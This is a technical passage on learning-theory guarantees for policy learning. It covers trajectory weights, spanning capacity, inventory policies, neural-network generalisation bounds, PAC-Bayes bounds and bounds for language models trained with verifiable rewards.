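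The smallest propensity must fall no faster than t^(−α), which rules out standard Thompson sampling and algorithms that choose without randomising. Adding random exploration at that rate meets this condition and, for α between 1/2 and 1, keeps the total regret during the experiment at order √n. But at α = 1/2, halving the worst-case bound for the policy learned afterwards takes 16 times as much data, so extra exploration would benefit later patients but leave participants somewhat worse off.

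Whitehouse and colleagues also reanalysed an adaptive experiment in Jordan that tested ways of helping refugees and local people find work. They confirmed that choosing the type of help for each person improved employment among Syrian refugees, though their estimates were generally more cautious than those of the original Bayesian analysis, which assumed a unique best policy.

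## Policies that act many times in sequence

The policies so far made one decision about each person, but many real policies make a series of decisions about the same person. For example, an employment office may decide every month for a year whether to coach an unemployed person, and coaching in March affects that person's situation in April. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each of H steps, the policy observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. A trajectory is the record of one person's states, actions and rewards.

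### The weight of a whole trajectory

A trajectory shows how a policy performs only if the policy would have taken the same action at every step. After the first disagreement, the person may pass through states that the policy would never have led to. The inverse-propensity score of a trajectory is therefore its total reward divided by the product of all H propensities if every action agrees with the policy, and zero otherwise. If a fair coin toss decides each month whether a person gets coaching, then over 12 months one trajectory in 4,096 agrees with a given policy on average, and it has a weight of 4,096.

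If the logged actions were drawn uniformly at random from A options, finding a policy within ε of the best in a finite class Π takes on the order of A^H log|Π| / ε² trajectories (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023, *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*). In the table, which assumes two actions, Bernstein's inequality bounds the expected largest error over 1,000 policies by 0.1.

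| Steps | Weight of a matching trajectory | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,900 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 5.8 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.5 billion |

The richness of the policy class contributes little to this growth. On n trajectories, a policy's estimate depends on its actions in at most nH states, so the Sauer-Shelah count uses nH points instead of n, which adds only about d log H to its logarithm. The weights grow more slowly if the logging policy resembles the policy being evaluated. If every matching action has a propensity of 0.9, the weight is only 3.5 after 12 steps, but it still reaches about 38,000 after 100.

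### Trajectory trees

A simulator that can restart from any state makes the weights unnecessary. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) uses one to choose a policy from a restricted class, even when the policy sees only part of the state. From the starting state, the simulator draws one outcome for each action, then one outcome for each action in each of the resulting states, and so on for H steps. Every policy follows one path through this tree, and the reward along that path is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. One tree therefore gives an estimate for every policy in the class, just as one case with all its potential outcomes would.

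With 12 steps and two actions, a tree takes 2 + 4 + … + 4,096 = 8,190 simulated steps. For the 1,000 policies above, 345 trees (2.8 million simulated steps) are enough, compared with 70 million recorded steps for importance weighting.

For an infinite class of VC dimension d, m trees contain at most m·2^H states. The logarithm of the number of labellings is then at most d(H log 2 + log(em/d)), so the number of trees has to grow roughly like dH/ε². For linear rules on two variables and 12 steps, about 10,000 trees bring the expected uniform deviation down to 0.1. Kakade's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, describes these bounds as independent of the number of states, linear in the complexity of the policy class and exponential in the horizon, where the exponential factor is the size of each tree.

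### Spanning capacity

For some policy classes, most of the tree is unnecessary. If each policy in a class acts in only one state, the class can reach only 2 state-action pairs at the first step of a 12-step tree, 3 at the second and 13 at the last. The simulator can skip the other branches, so a tree takes at most 90 simulated steps instead of 8,190.

Jia and colleagues turn this into a general measure. Their spanning capacity C(Π) is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at any one step of any deterministic environment. It never exceeds A^H, the number of policies, or the total number of state-action pairs. It is at most A for one-step problems, H + 1 for policies that act in a single state, and of order H^ℓ for policies that act in at most ℓ states.

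A policy class with finite VC dimension can still have a large spanning capacity. Suppose the office coaches everyone whose employability score is below a threshold c. These threshold policies have VC dimension 1. Everyone starts with a score of 4, which becomes 6 with coaching and 2 without. In the next month, a score of 6 becomes 7 with coaching and 5 without, and a score of 2 becomes 3 with coaching and 1 without. The environment works like a binary search for c, so after three decisions, eight different thresholds lead to eight different pairs of score and action. With 12 months and a finer score, there are 4,096 such pairs. If only one of them gives a reward, each trajectory tests one pair, so the probability that 1,000 trajectories include the rewarded pair is at most about 24 per cent.

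For a fixed horizon, a policy class with finite VC dimension is still learnable, because trajectory trees work for any such class. But the amount of data needed can double with each additional step, whereas in one-step problems the VC dimension alone determines the rate.

With a simulator, the worst-case number of samples needed scales with the spanning capacity C(Π). Jia and colleagues prove that every method needs at least on the order of C(Π)/ε² samples in the worst case, and that trajectory trees need at most on the order of H·C(Π) log|Π| / ε². For infinite classes, the Natarajan dimension replaces log|Π|, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that C(Π) equals the worst-case coverability over environments. This means that every environment has a data distribution under which no policy in the class visits a state-action pair more than C(Π) times as often as it appears in the data,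 so when C(Π) is small, a well-chosen log can have small weights.

### Learning without a simulator

An employment office cannot return a person to an earlier month and try a different action. It can only run a policy from the start and observe the result. In this online setting, a small spanning capacity is still necessary for learning from few trajectories, but no longer sufficient. For every ℓ from 2 to H, Jia and colleagues construct a class with capacity at most of order H^(4ℓ+2) that requires on the order of 1/ε^ℓ trajectories, as long as 1/ε^ℓ is below 2^(H/3). Since ℓ can be arbitrarily large when the horizon is long, no fixed polynomial in the capacity, H and 1/ε can bound the number of trajectories needed.

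The construction resembles a set of 2^(2H) combination locks. Each trajectory starts at one of them, and in a small share of the locks the right sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The learner almost never sees the same lock twice, and it can't tell from the states whether it has already made a mistake. With a simulator, it could return to the same lock and try every step in turn.

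Jia and colleagues add a condition, the sunflower property, that makes online learning feasible. It requires a core of K policies and, for each policy in the class, a set of at most D states. Any stretch of a trajectory that a policy in the class could produce must either agree with a core policy or pass through one of the states in that policy's set. For policies that act in a single state, the core can be the policy that never acts and the H policies that act in every state at one particular step. Each possible trajectory agrees with exactly one of these H + 1 policies. With 12 steps, running them equally often therefore gives weights of 13 instead of 4,096, which cuts the 5.8 million trajectories in the first table to about 19,000.

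The paper's general algorithm, POPLER, needs on the order of K²(1/ε² + H·D⁶·C(Π)/ε⁴) log|Π| trajectories. For policies that act in a single state, with ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants and further logarithms, this bound is smaller than the importance-weighting bound only for 26 or more steps. The paper leaves open whether online learning requires the sunflower property or whether a weaker condition would be enough.

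### Inventory policies replayed on recorded demand

Some sequential problems need neither weights nor a simulator. For example, a shop's daily orders change its stock but usually not its customers' demand, so the shop can use a year of recorded demand to work out exactly what any ordering policy would have cost. Xie, Ma and Xin (2024), in *VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, study this case with N independent demand sequences of T periods each. Within a sequence, demand may depend on earlier demand in any way. The cost is averaged over periods and includes holding stock, keeping customers waiting and, in some versions, a fixed charge per order.

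Uniform convergence bounds limit the generalisation error, which is the largest amount by which any policy's true cost exceeds its average recorded cost. The expected generalisation error is also an upper bound on the expected regret.

| Policy | Parameters | Expected generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Base-stock: always order up to S | 1 | √(1/N) |
| (s, S): when stock falls to s, order up to S | 2 | √(log T / N) |
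| Time-varying base-stock: in period t, order up to Sₜ | about T | √(1/N) |

The policy with about T parameters thus has a smaller bound than the one with two, although only when orders carry no fixed charge.

When a policy has a single level S, its cost on a given demand sequence is a convex function of S, so the levels that keep the cost below a given limit form an interval. The m intervals for m sequences have 2m endpoints. As S increases, the pattern of which sequences stay within their limits can change only at those endpoints, so at most 2m + 1 patterns occur. Shattering the m sequences requires 2^m patterns, which exceeds 2m + 1 for m ≥ 3. The pseudodimension is therefore at most 2 for any T.

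Under an (s, S) policy, the shop orders again once demand since the last order reaches the gap Δ = S − s, so the order dates depend only on Δ. They change only when Δ crosses the total demand of some run of consecutive periods, and each demand sequence has fewer than T²/2 such runs. Between crossings, the cost is again convex in S. So m sequences allow at most about m²T² patterns, and the pseudodimension is at most 26 for a year of daily demand and 33 for ten years.

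Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(log T / (N log log T)), so the growth with T is almost unavoidable. In their examples, demand is 1 for P − 1 days, then ½ for one day, then zero. The shop orders up to Δ − 1 whenever total demand since the last order reaches Δ, and it ends up owing half a unit forever if and only if Δ divides P. For example, four sequences could have P = 105, 70, 42 and 30, each the product of three of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7. By choosing which of these primes to multiply into Δ, the shop can produce any pattern of good and bad outcomes across the four sequences. A longer horizon leaves room for more primes, and so for more such sequences.

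This sensitivity to Δ also explains why using a grid of values for s and S does not remove the dependence on T. Xie and colleagues give a demand sequence that alternates between 1 and a very small amount. For this sequence, every policy on a given grid has an excess cost that does not shrink as the grid gets finer. If demand comes in whole units, the bound no longer depends on T.

Time-varying policies, which set a level for each period, can shatter on the order of T sequences, so their pseudodimension gives only the bound √(T/N). Because the pseudodimension counts differences of any size, Xie and colleagues instead use the fat-shattering dimension P(γ), the size of the largest set that the class shatters at scale 2γ in Rudelson and Vershynin's sense. They prove that this dimension is at most 2/γ + 1 for the stock level in any period, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

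The proof sorts the shattered sequences by the date of the last relevant order. For each sequence, some policy ends with high stock on that sequence and low stock on all the others. After adjusting for the thresholds, demand after the last order must therefore be at least 2γ lower on that sequence than on the others. These gaps add up from one sequence to the next, and because stock and demand are bounded, there can be only about 1/γ of them.

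The integral of √P(γ) can replace the entropy integral, as in Rudelson and Vershynin's result, but here the integrand has an extra factor of √(log(2/γ)). Because P(γ) is at most of order 1/γ, the integral is finite and does not depend on T, as for monotone functions of one variable. The contraction lemma then extends the bound from stock levels to costs. The class can therefore shatter T sequences only with margins of order 1/√T or less.

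Earlier bounds for time-varying policies all grew with T. The best of them, even for independent demand, was of order √(T/N), so a year of daily demand would require 365 times as many sequences as a single day for the same accuracy.

### The inventory simulations

Xie and colleagues set the daily holding cost at 1 per unit and the cost of a waiting customer at 9, and drew whole-number demand between 0 and 20. With 20 sequences, regret did not grow for any of the three classes as T rose from 20 to 100. For a single period, the learned policy cost 2.9 per cent more than the optimal one.

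The theoretical bound is much larger than the simulated regret. For a single base-stock level, costs lie between 0 and 180, and for any cost limit, 20 sequences allow at most 41 patterns of costs above and below it. The union bound then limits the expected regret to 110 per period, while the optimal policy costs about 9. For one period, the bound is more than 400 times the simulated regret.

With few sequences, a simpler class often did better. When orders had a fixed charge, Xie and colleagues compared (s, S) policies with a version that learns only S and sets the gap between s and S with a standard formula for economic order sizes. The simpler version usually had lower costs on small samples, and the full class had lower costs on larger ones. Without a fixed charge, a single base-stock level also did better than time-varying levels on small samples.

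They also compared replaying whole sequences with a method that estimates demand separately for each period and treats the periods as independent. For horizons of 2 and 5 periods, the second method was better when demand was independent, but with 12 or more sequences and 5 periods, the cost of replaying was less than 2 per cent higher. When demand was correlated over time, replaying usually won, most clearly when high demand tended to follow low demand.

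Replaying requires records of demand, not just sales. If a shop sells out, its records don't show how many more customers would have come, so they depend on its old policy. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that customers wait when an item is out of stock.

### Weighting states instead of sequences

In most sequential problems, actions influence what happens next, and a useful simulator is rare. If the same rules govern every step, however, an analyst can weight single steps instead of whole trajectories. Liao, Qi and colleagues develop this approach for mobile health in *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Their example is HeartSteps, a study with five decisions a day about whether to encourage physical activity. They define a policy's value as its long-run average reward.

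Each step receives the weight

ω(s, a) = (long-run share of time the policy spends in state s) × (probability that it takes action a there) / (share of the data with state s and action a).

Suppose a policy spends half its time in a state that makes up a quarter of the data, and in that state always takes an action that the study chose with probability one half. The weight on that state and action is 0.5/(0.25 × 0.5) = 4, however long the study lasts. If we instead weighted by the inverse of the product of propensities, a single week of 35 decisions, each randomized with probability one half, would give a weight of about 34 billion.

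Liao and colleagues combine the weights with a second function, the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average from each state and action. As with doubly robust scores, the estimate converges to the true value if either the weights or this function is correct. Athey and Wager's outcome and propensity models are the same for every rule, but the weights and the second function depend on the policy, so they must be estimated accurately for all policies in the class at once.

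Three coverage assumptions keep the weights finite.

- Overlap holds for every action at every decision, whatever had happened before.
- Every state occurs in the data with positive probability.
- Under every policy in the class, each state can be reached from every other.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy when there are many states, because the rarest one determines the largest possible weight. The model also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that matters for what happens next.

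For n participants and policies with p parameters, Liao and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(p/n) + p·n^(−β). The exponent β can be any number below 1/(1 + α), where α, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the classes for the two functions are.

Both terms come from entropy integrals. If a policy's probabilities change smoothly with its p parameters, the policy class has entropy of order p log(1/ε), and chaining turns this into √(p/n). The exponent 1/(1 + α) is usual for regression over functions with entropy of order ε^(−2α). Chaining within distance δ of the true function bounds the sampling error by order δ^(1−α)/√n, and setting this equal to δ² gives a squared regression error of order n^(−1/(1+α)). The condition α < 1 holds exactly when Dudley's integral converges.

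| α | Limit of β | Participants before the first term dominates, for p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 15 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 125 |
| 3/4 | 0.57 | 78,000 |

The last column ignores constants, but it shows that the "lower-order" term can dominate in any realistic study if the functions are complicated.

Qi and Liao (2020), in *Robust Batch Policy Learning in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a bound that shrinks with the total number of decision points, not just the number of participants, and is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. A study with 40 people and 210 decisions each then counts as 8,400 observations, which makes the rate about 14 times smaller. The bound assumes that the influence of the starting state gradually fades under every policy. Their method also allows for some uncertainty about how long the policy will run and from which state. It maximises the worst average reward over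 all state distributions within a distance c of the policy's long-run distribution. For c = 0.1, this worst case is one tenth of the lowest possible reward plus nine tenths of the average of the lowest 90 per cent of rewards.

### Faster rates for continuous actions

The regret in the inventory simulations was far below the bounds partly because a slightly wrong stock level costs very little. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, use this observation to derive convergence rates for regret. Their learner estimates Q*(x, a), the best achievable future reward after action a in state x, with an error of order 1/√n, and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

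Suppose an action at distance r from the best one loses at least a constant times r^p, and the estimation error changes by at most order r^q/√n over that distance. The learner picks that action only if the change in error is at least as large as the loss, so r^p is at most of order r^q/√n. Solving for r gives regret of order n^(−p/(2(p−q))). With p = 2, this is 1/√n for q = 0, n^(−2/3) for q = 1/2 and 1/n for q = 1.

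The one-period stock problem has p = 2 if demand has a positive density near the best stock level. It has q = 1 because the slope of the cost error is proportional to the error in the estimated distribution of demand. Its regret therefore shrinks like 1/n.

A second exponent, m, accounts for states where the loss grows unusually slowly, and has the same role as the margin condition. Regret shrinks at the rate n^(−min{p/(2(p−q)), (m+1)/(2m)}), and Wang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. For m = 2, regret shrinks no faster than n^(−3/4), however smooth the errors are. Wang and colleagues also verify that q is positive in models of inventory control and service allocation.

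These results compare the learner with the best possible policy, not the best in a restricted class. They also assume that the 1/√n estimate of Q* is available. This is most plausible when the analyst knows how the system works and has to learn only the distribution of random events, such as demand.

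## Neural-network policies

The fast rates for continuous actions assume a good estimate of Q*. When the states are images, text or long medical histories, analysts usually represent that estimate, the policy, or both with a neural network. Each of the network's L layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network used as a policy outputs one number per action and chooses the action with the largest. Such networks often have more weights than there are cases, and they can fit random labels perfectly, so counting the labellings they can produce gives no guarantee.

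### Counting weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) gives the VC dimension d of ReLU networks with L layers of width W as order L²W², up to logarithms. With 5 layers of width 1,024, this is about 26 million. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images, so the bound 27.5√(d/n) on the Rademacher complexity is about 575, although the complexity of yes-or-no rules never exceeds 1. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about 20 billion images.

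A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what holds without any data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, report that standard bounds on MNIST are vacuous even for small networks with 72 units in the first layer.

### Covering a network layer by layer

A network with many small weights may be simpler than their number suggests, so Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, derive covering numbers from the size of the weights. They use two norms for each layer i. The spectral norm sᵢ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. The other norm, bᵢ, measures how far the weight matrix is from a fixed reference matrix, such as zero. It is the sum of the lengths of the rows of their difference, where each row corresponds to one unit's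 incoming weights.

The proof covers one layer at a time.

1. A layer's output is a weighted average of outputs that use a single weight each, scaled up by a factor that depends on bᵢ. The sampling argument for convex hulls therefore applies. About bᵢ²/ε² draws approximate the output to within ε when the layer's inputs have typical length 1, and each draw has at most 2W² possible results.
2. Each later layer j multiplies an error made in layer i by at most sⱼ, so the early layers need finer covers.
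3. The cover of the whole network combines the covers of the layers, so their entropies add up. Bartlett and colleagues divide the permitted error among the layers to make the total small.

For inputs with a root-mean-square length of 1, the result is

log N(ε) ≤ (log(2W²)/ε²) · (s₁s₂⋯s_L)² · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))³.

The width now enters only through a logarithm, but the entropy is of order ε⁻², the growth rate at which Dudley's integral starts to diverge. Chaining therefore has to stop at a positive scale, which adds a factor of log n.

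To turn this into an error rate, Bartlett and colleagues use a margin loss like the one for weighted votes. The margin is the network's output for the correct label minus its largest other output. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate exceeds the share of training cases with a margin of at most γ by no more than

8/n + 72 log(2W) log(n) / (γ√n) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2) + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

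For a network with 5 layers of width 1,024, 60,000 cases, and every norm and the margin set to 1, the middle term is 276, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It falls below 1 only at about 21 billion cases. These settings are very favorable to the bound, because a layer can have sᵢ = bᵢ = 1 only if a single unit in it is active. If each weight matrix is a rotation, then sᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 1,024, and the term is about 282,000.

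Part of the excess comes from simplifications in the formula. In this example, the entropy of the margin loss is at most 7,278/ε², and the chain should stop where the entropy equals n/9, or 6,667. This bound on the entropy already exceeds 6,667 at radius 1, so adding links does not help, and the best version of Dudley's bound is no better than the trivial one. With the best stopping point, the complexity term falls below 1 at about 89 million cases. For policy learning, the bound must also be multiplied by the largest case weight, as with weighted votes.

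The norms are more useful for comparing learning problems than for certifying a network. Bartlett and colleagues divided the margins of the image classifier AlexNet by the complexity term. The resulting margins were much smaller for random labels than for true ones, and smaller for photographs than for handwritten digits.

Later work improved the formula. Ledent and colleagues (2019) point out in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* that a bound based on the distance from the initial weights, unlike one that counts weights, shrinks to order 1/√n if training barely moves the weights. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) gives an entropy of order ε^(−2p/(2+p)), and a smaller p makes the bound measure each weight matrix more nearly by its rank. This entropy always grows more slowly than ε^(−2) as ε shrinks, so Dudley's integral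 converges, but the formula has a leading constant of 288.

### Norms that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm-based bounds can grow with the sample size n, a more serious problem than large constants. They trained networks with 5 layers of width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes, until 99 per cent of the training cases had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the bounds grew like n^(0.68). Doubling the data lowered the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60 per cent. The bounds behaved better with larger batches (more training cases per update).

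### Regret rates for deep off-policy learning

Bounds based on the number of weights can still give a convergence rate if the network grows slowly with the sample size. In *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds by Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) use half of the data to train networks that predict outcomes and propensities. On the other half, they choose the network policy with the highest doubly robust estimate. The policy is randomized, with a softmax function turning the network's outputs into probabilities of choosing each action.

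The rate comes from balancing estimation error against approximation error. A network with K non-zero weights of limited size has entropy of order K log(1/ε), ignoring further logarithms, so chaining gives an estimation error of order √(K/n). A network of that size can approximate a function of d variables with smoothness β to within about K^(−β/d). The two errors are equal when K = n^(d/(2β+d)), and each is then n^(−β/(2β+d)). Chen and colleagues prove this rate, up to logarithms, for regret against the best smooth lottery, where β is the smaller of the smoothness of the policies and that of the outcome and propensity functions.

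Chen and colleagues assume that the covariates lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a higher-dimensional space, so d can be smaller than the number of recorded variables. Photographs of one object from different angles, for example, have many pixels but vary in only a few ways.

| Dimension d | Smoothness β | Regret bound | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
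| 10 | 5 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 10 | 1 | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
| 784 (every pixel of an MNIST image) | 1 | n^(−1/786) | 4 × 10²³⁶ times |

The rate is always slower than 1/√n because the policy class grows with the sample. The outcome and propensity models can therefore be less accurate than Athey and Wager's theory requires. The product of the two models' errors is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which can be larger than 1/√n but is smaller than the error from choosing the policy.

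The other assumptions are unconfoundedness, overlap and bounded outcomes. The theorem also requires training to find the network with the highest estimated value, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. To compare the learned policy with the best possible policy, Chen and colleagues add a margin condition. It ensures that a randomized policy with smoothly varying probabilities can come close to a rule that switches abruptly between actions, but it doesn't improve the rate as such a condition did for linear rules. The bound grows with the number of actions raised to a power between 2 and 4, and its constant depends on the area and curvature of the surface, so an analyst cannot compute it from data.

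### How uniform convergence can fail for trained networks

Training produces only some of the networks in the class, and these tend to work well. Nagarajan and Kolter construct problems in which uniform convergence fails even when applied only to these networks. The simplest problem uses a linear classifier, which we can treat as a policy if the label is the better of two treatments and is recorded for every patient.

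1. Each patient has a few informative measurements and D measurements of pure noise. The informative ones are 2yu, where the label y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise vector is normal with a squared length of about 32.
2. Starting from zero, the learner takes one gradient step per patient. The learned weights are 2nu on the informative measurements and the sum of the patients' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, on the rest.
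3. For a new patient, the informative part adds 4 in the right direction. The noise part adds a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With 1,000 patients and a million noise measurements this is about 1, so the policy is wrong for about 4 patients in 100,000.
4. For a patient in the sample, the learned weights contain that patient's own noise vector, which adds another 32 in the right direction. The policy is therefore right for the whole sample.
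5. Now reverse the sign of every noise measurement in the sample but keep the labels. For each mirrored patient the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the policy is wrong for all of them.

Normal noise is symmetric, so the mirrored sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a set of unlikely samples, but that set must be the same for all policies. If its probability is less than one half, some sample and its mirror image both lie outside it. The bound must then be at least as large as the gap between the true value of the policy learned from one and that policy's estimated value on the other, which is nearly 1. Even the tightest possible two-sided uniform bound is therefore vacuous, although every policy in the class is nearly perfect.

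Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in ordinary training. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. With n training points, the test error fell like 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all of the new points, even when it had been trained on about 60,000 points. They conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small distortions near the training points.

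In these examples, the mirrored sample underrates a good policy, whereas regret depends on how much the sample overrates the learned one. A one-sided bound, which limits only overrating, could therefore be small. Standard proofs cannot benefit from this because they use Rademacher complexity, which is the same in both directions since reversing all the random signs does not change it. Nagarajan and Kolter's result also does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

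### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a surrogate for the learned rule. The surrogate is what the learner would produce on average if part of its data were replaced with fresh random draws, and it has the same expected true error as the learned rule. If the learned rule makes no mistakes on the sample, its expected true error equals the surrogate's expected sample error plus the surrogate's expected generalisation gap.

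In one example, each input has 40 yes-or-no features, and the label says whether at most 20 of them are "yes". The learner answers correctly except on its training points with every feature flipped. With 1,000 training points, it errs on fewer than one input in a billion, but it gets every answer wrong on the flipped sample. If the surrogate forgets 20 of the 40 features of each training point, the theorem of Negrea and colleagues bounds the learner's expected error by 0.007. This shows that uniform convergence can be part of the explanation for the low error, although counting the errors directly gives a far better bound here. An analyst also has to find a suitable surrogate, and one that forgets everything or nothing only restates the problem.

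In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) instead use the sample to narrow the class. They study linear regression with a few useful variables, a huge number of nearly useless ones, and label noise of variance σ². The learner chooses the smallest weight vector that fits every noisy label exactly. The error of this vector still converges to σ², the lowest possible value.

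The largest gap between sample error and true error grows without limit over all weight vectors no longer than the learned one. Even for the vectors that the learner typically produces, a two-sided bound cannot fall below 3σ², because a vector learned from a mirrored sample has a sample error of at least 4σ². But among vectors that fit the sample exactly and are at most α times as long as the shortest such vector, the largest gap converges to α²σ². A learner that fits the sample exactly with a vector 10 per cent longer than the shortest thus has a true error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

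This explanation needs exact constants. An earlier general bound for rules with small error on the sample had a factor of 200,000 log³ n, but Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro need a factor of 1. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove a bound with sharp enough constants for any class of linear predictors that fit normally distributed data exactly. Their bound depends on the Gaussian width of the class, the expected supremum that generic chaining estimates. It also covers learners that minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of the length of the weight vector.

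These replies concern prediction, where a perfect fit to the sample is meaningful. Logged decisions rarely show which action was best, so a perfect fit may be due only to luck, as with the training course that had no effect.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The main alternative to a single bound for the whole class is a bound that differs between policies. Suppose the analyst assigns each policy π in a countable class a prior weight P(π) before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1. The union bound can then give each policy its own share δP(π) of the permitted failure probability. If scores lie in an interval of width B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy satisfies

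V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − B √((log(1/P(π)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A policy that the analyst gave a high prior probability P(π) has a small penalty, however large the class is. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to randomised policies, where the learner chooses a probability distribution Q over policies after seeing the data and draws a policy from Q for each case. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) replaces log(1/P(π)), and in a standard version log(2√n/δ) replaces log(1/δ).

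For networks, P and Q can be normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, with P centred on the initial weights and Q on the learned weights. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two weight vectors divided by 2s², whatever the number of weights. If the distance is 10 and s = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000, and with 60,000 cases and B = 1 the penalty is 0.20 at 95 per cent confidence. A larger s lowers the penalty, but the added noise in the weights may ruin the network's performance.

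Dziugaite and Roy searched for the distribution Q with the best bound and obtained the first non-vacuous numerical bounds for networks with millions of weights and far fewer training cases. Their guarantee covers the randomised network, not the original one. This distinction matters because Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, in their examples, PAC-Bayes bounds for the original classifier are also nearly vacuous. They suggest that randomising or compressing a network may work by removing small distortions left by training.

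### PAC-Bayes for logged decisions

PAC-Bayes suits policy learning because a randomised policy is a distribution Q over deterministic ones. The probability that it chooses an action for a person is the probability that a rule drawn from Q chooses that action. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, use this view to bound a policy's value from inverse-propensity scores. They choose the policy by optimising the bound, aiming to find one that is provably better than the policy that produced the logged data.

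Suppose a log has 100,000 cases, ten equally likely actions and outcomes between 0 and 1, so scores range from 0 to 10. With a divergence of 100 from the prior, the standard bound subtracts 0.23 from the estimated value. If half of the outcomes are 1, a variance-based bound subtracts about 0.11. When the log's average outcome is 0.5, the standard bound certifies the learned policy as an improvement only if its estimated value exceeds 0.73, and the variance-based bound only if it exceeds 0.61. Maximising such a bound is a form of pessimism, with a penalty that grows with the divergence from the prior.

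*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) compared such methods experimentally. Randomised neural-network policies learned from logged data with a PAC-Bayes method had competitive rewards and non-vacuous guarantees. The PAC-Bayes bounds on total regret were loose for algorithms that learn while they act.

### Bounds for language models

Many recent bounds for language models do not apply to the model in its original form. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, note that an earlier non-vacuous bound for LLaMA2 covers versions that store each weight in 2 bits. That bound may not hold for the full-precision model. Their own bounds are for unmodified networks.

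*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the expected performance of an optimised prompt, with the model held fixed. Whether the bound is useful depends on the prior. With 200 examples, a uniform prior over sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of a million gives a penalty of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prior from a language model that gives the average token in the prompt a probability of 1/10 reduces the penalty to 0.35.

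*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the average loss in predicting the next token. It measures complexity by the number of active features in a sparse dictionary, not by the number of weights. The table gives losses in bits.

| Model | Calibration sample | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Loss from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
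| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

The bound of 14.84 bits corresponds to choosing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, while the measured loss corresponds to about 165. GPT-2's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so the bound is non-vacuous but far from the model's real performance.

### A useful guarantee for a language-model policy

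The strongest of these results is in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), which bounds the expected reward of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model is a policy in the sense of the earlier sections, with the prompt as the covariate and the response as the action. The learner needs no propensities because it can generate and check its own responses to every prompt.

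The model's responses are random, and their distribution depends on the policy. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the policy. For each possible token, they add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to the model's score, then choose the token with the highest total. This reproduces the usual sampling exactly. The response is then a fixed function of the policy, the prompt and the noise, and the noise has the same distribution for every policy.

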